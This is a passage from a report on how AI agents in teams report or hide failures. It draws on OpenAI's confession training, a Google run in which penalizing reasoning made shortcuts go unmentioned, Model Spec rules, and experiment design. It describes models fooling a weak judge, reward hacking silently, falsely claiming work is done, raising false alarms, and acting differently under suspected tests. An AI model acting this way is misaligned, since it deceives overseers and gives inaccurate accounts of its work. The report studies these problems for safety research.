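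Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those violations.

The researchers also trained the model with a weak judge. The model learned to write answers that fooled the judge, and the true accuracy of those answers fell. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth and pointing to evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

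Almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions would therefore help little with old prices that C believes are current. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept, with training on a relatively small scale, and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

A false "done" can still reach the coordinator under this method. For the market report, C's host could request a confession after each section and send it to the coordinator with the section. If the coordinator rejects sections because of what C admits, and developers later train C to get more sections accepted, C will again lose points for being honest.

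### When training penalizes the admission

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. This meant the model could lose reward for admitting a shortcut. It could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, as intended, but also by no longer writing about them.

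Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, silent shortcuts became about four times as common.

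In a comparable run where the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalizing C for admitting failure has the same effect as lowering *r* in the calculation above. If an honest report earns 0.4 but the penalty for the admission is 0.3, C is left with only 0.1 and does better by bluffing. Developers might introduce such a penalty by accident. For example, if a grader deducts a point whenever C's message mentions a missing price, a table that lists two prices as missing scores worse than one that leaves them out without saying so. If the grader instead counts the prices in the table, both versions lose the same amount and C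 has no reason to hide the gap.

The Google result comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. It also concerns reasoning, and a model may treat a message to a teammate differently, although the incentive is the same in both cases.

### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. It asks a model that can't carry out an instruction to "be explicit about this" and follow the remaining instructions, or to refuse if there is no way to proceed. If C found 38 of 40 prices, it would deliver those 38 and say that two are missing.

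OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Honesty and transparency is one of the new version's five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", which covers doubts as well as clear failures.

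*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several changes that matter for agents. Models should flag any evidence that they are misaligned or that human oversight of them is compromised. They also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating. If C isn't allowed to buy the data license, it should report this rather than ask D to buy it. Users can now explicitly switch off the principle "Control and communicate side effects", which nobody could override before.

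Under the 2025 text, instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have authority, but the output of tools and of the model itself does not. So if B's message "C has failed, buy the license now" reaches the coordinator as a tool result, the coordinator should weigh it as information rather than follow it as an order.

An agent's duty to say that it hasn't carried out an instruction most naturally applies toward whoever gave the instruction. If the coordinator assigns the price task in the role of a user, C should report back to it. B gave C no instruction, so this rule doesn't clearly require C to tell B that the prices aren't coming, even if B is waiting for them. A designer can fix this by listing in the assignment which agents C should notify. The assignment should also allow for a failure report, because an instruction to return only a table of prices could discourage C from adding a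 warning.

Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasizing character and virtue more, while the Model Spec relies on rules. A rule that names who should receive a failure report is easier to test than a general habit of honesty, but the habit could extend to teammates that no rule mentions.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behavior. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and is exploring new training methods.

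### Training or software

A team could skip the training and have the surrounding software enforce announcements. C's host could refuse to deliver a section until C has filled in a field for missing items, and it could alert the coordinator when C's process ends or C misses a promised update. The software can apply these rules to every model, including those the team didn't train. Engineers can also test the rules directly, and later training can't weaken them.

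But the software often can't tell whether a report is true. C can write "none" in the field for missing items even when two prices are missing. The host can catch this by counting the prices, but it can't easily tell whether C compared the right products or how confident C is in the result. The team depends on the model's honesty for that. A model that has learned to report problems can also do so in teams without such software.

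Training rarely makes a behavior completely reliable. If workers falsely claim success in 1% of sections, a team of 1,000 workers that each write one section will produce about ten false claims. A coordinator that has come to trust its workers may also check them less, so the remaining false claims could do more damage.

The PALADIN results suggest combining the two approaches. Training alone raised Gemma's recovery rate by about 38 percentage points, and adding the lookup, which is part of the surrounding software, raised it by another 28. In the market report, the host could announce crashes and count the prices, while C could explain what went wrong and say which prices it doubts.

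### The problem of false alarms

An agent that has learned to report problems may also report some that don't exist. Suppose 10 out of every 100 sections have a serious problem and the workers flag nine of them. If they also flag 5% of the good sections, about a third of their warnings are false. If they flag 25% of the good sections, 71% of their warnings are false. The coordinator then has to investigate more than 31 sections to find nine bad ones, and might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

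Kraishan measured a rate close to 25%. But some of those complaints may have been justified, because the simulated environments produced errors of their own, such as failed logins.

Higher rewards for failure reports make this worse. If a correct section earns 1 point and a report earns 0.6, C loses only 0.4 points by flagging good work. Developers could penalize false alarms, but they would need to know which sections were good, and the penalty would also discourage C from reporting real problems when it isn't sure. Separate confessions don't remove the problem either. In some cases in OpenAI's tests, the model confessed to breaking instructions it had followed.

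False alarms take less work to check when reports are specific. The coordinator would have to check all forty prices if C wrote "Some prices may be unreliable", but only one entry if C wrote "I found two different prices for this bicycle and used the newer one". Training can also reward specific reports more accurately, because a grader can check whether the two prices exist. For minor doubts, the coordinator could add a footnote instead of stopping the report.

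### How to compare the norms

An experiment that includes only crashes could favor a bad norm. For example, a rule to replace every worker that is silent for one minute would do very well if every silent worker had crashed. A fair comparison also has to include slow workers, workers that produce wrong output, and runs in which nothing goes wrong.

The experimenters could use tasks in which one worker has information that nobody else can supply, as in UnCoBench, and run each task under five conditions.

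| Condition | What the experimenters do to C | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Nothing | Finishes the task without false warnings |
| Crash | Stop its process partway through | Notices, then recovers the work or reports the gap |
| Delay | Hold back a tool's reply, then release it | Avoids repeating actions that it can't undo |
| Wrong output | Change a value in a tool's reply but keep its format | Catches the error before relying on it |
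| Known obstacle | Deny it access to the data | Reports the problem promptly and doesn't invent results |

One group of teams would follow no special norm, six groups would each follow one of the candidate norms, and another would follow all six. The combined group is needed because norms can overlap. For example, having C leave a notice with a server may add little if its teammates already detect when it misses a promised update. If a norm can be implemented through either training or software, the experimenters should test the two versions separately.

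Each condition also tests the explanation. Announcing before stopping should help when C knows about an obstacle, but not when its process dies without warning. If teams with this norm also do better after sudden crashes, the norm must be changing something else, such as how often workers save their notes.

Some of the planned faults in Kraishan's experiment never occurred, so experimenters should record how often each fault takes effect. They should also run each task several times without a fault, because agents don't always reach the same result even when everything works.

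Kraishan used a language model to judge the agents' reactions, without telling it which trials contained a fault. The judge agreed fairly well with a human on whether an agent had treated a result as a problem, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It scored only 0.47 when it had to distinguish three kinds of reaction. Grading would depend less on such judgments if the agents' reports had fixed fields.

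Experimenters testing trained norms should hold back some types of fault and some tools from training. They should also grade the results with a different model from the one that wrote the training examples. The tasks should look like normal work, because agents may behave better if they suspect a test. Mowshowitz notes that the current Model Spec asks models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even in an apparent simulation, but experimenters shouldn't assume that models always do.

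The experiment would be large but feasible. Each group would need about 290 independent runs per condition to reliably distinguish a 70% success rate from an 80% one. Eight groups and five conditions would require about 11,600 runs, less than half the number in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, so the experimenters would need many different tasks.

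They should also report hidden failures, false alarms, duplicated actions, abandoned tasks and running costs separately, because teams will weigh these differently. Suppose one norm leaves 5 hidden failures and 20 false alarms per 100 tasks, while another leaves 10 hidden failures and 2 false alarms. If the norms are otherwise equal, the first is better only if a hidden failure does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm.
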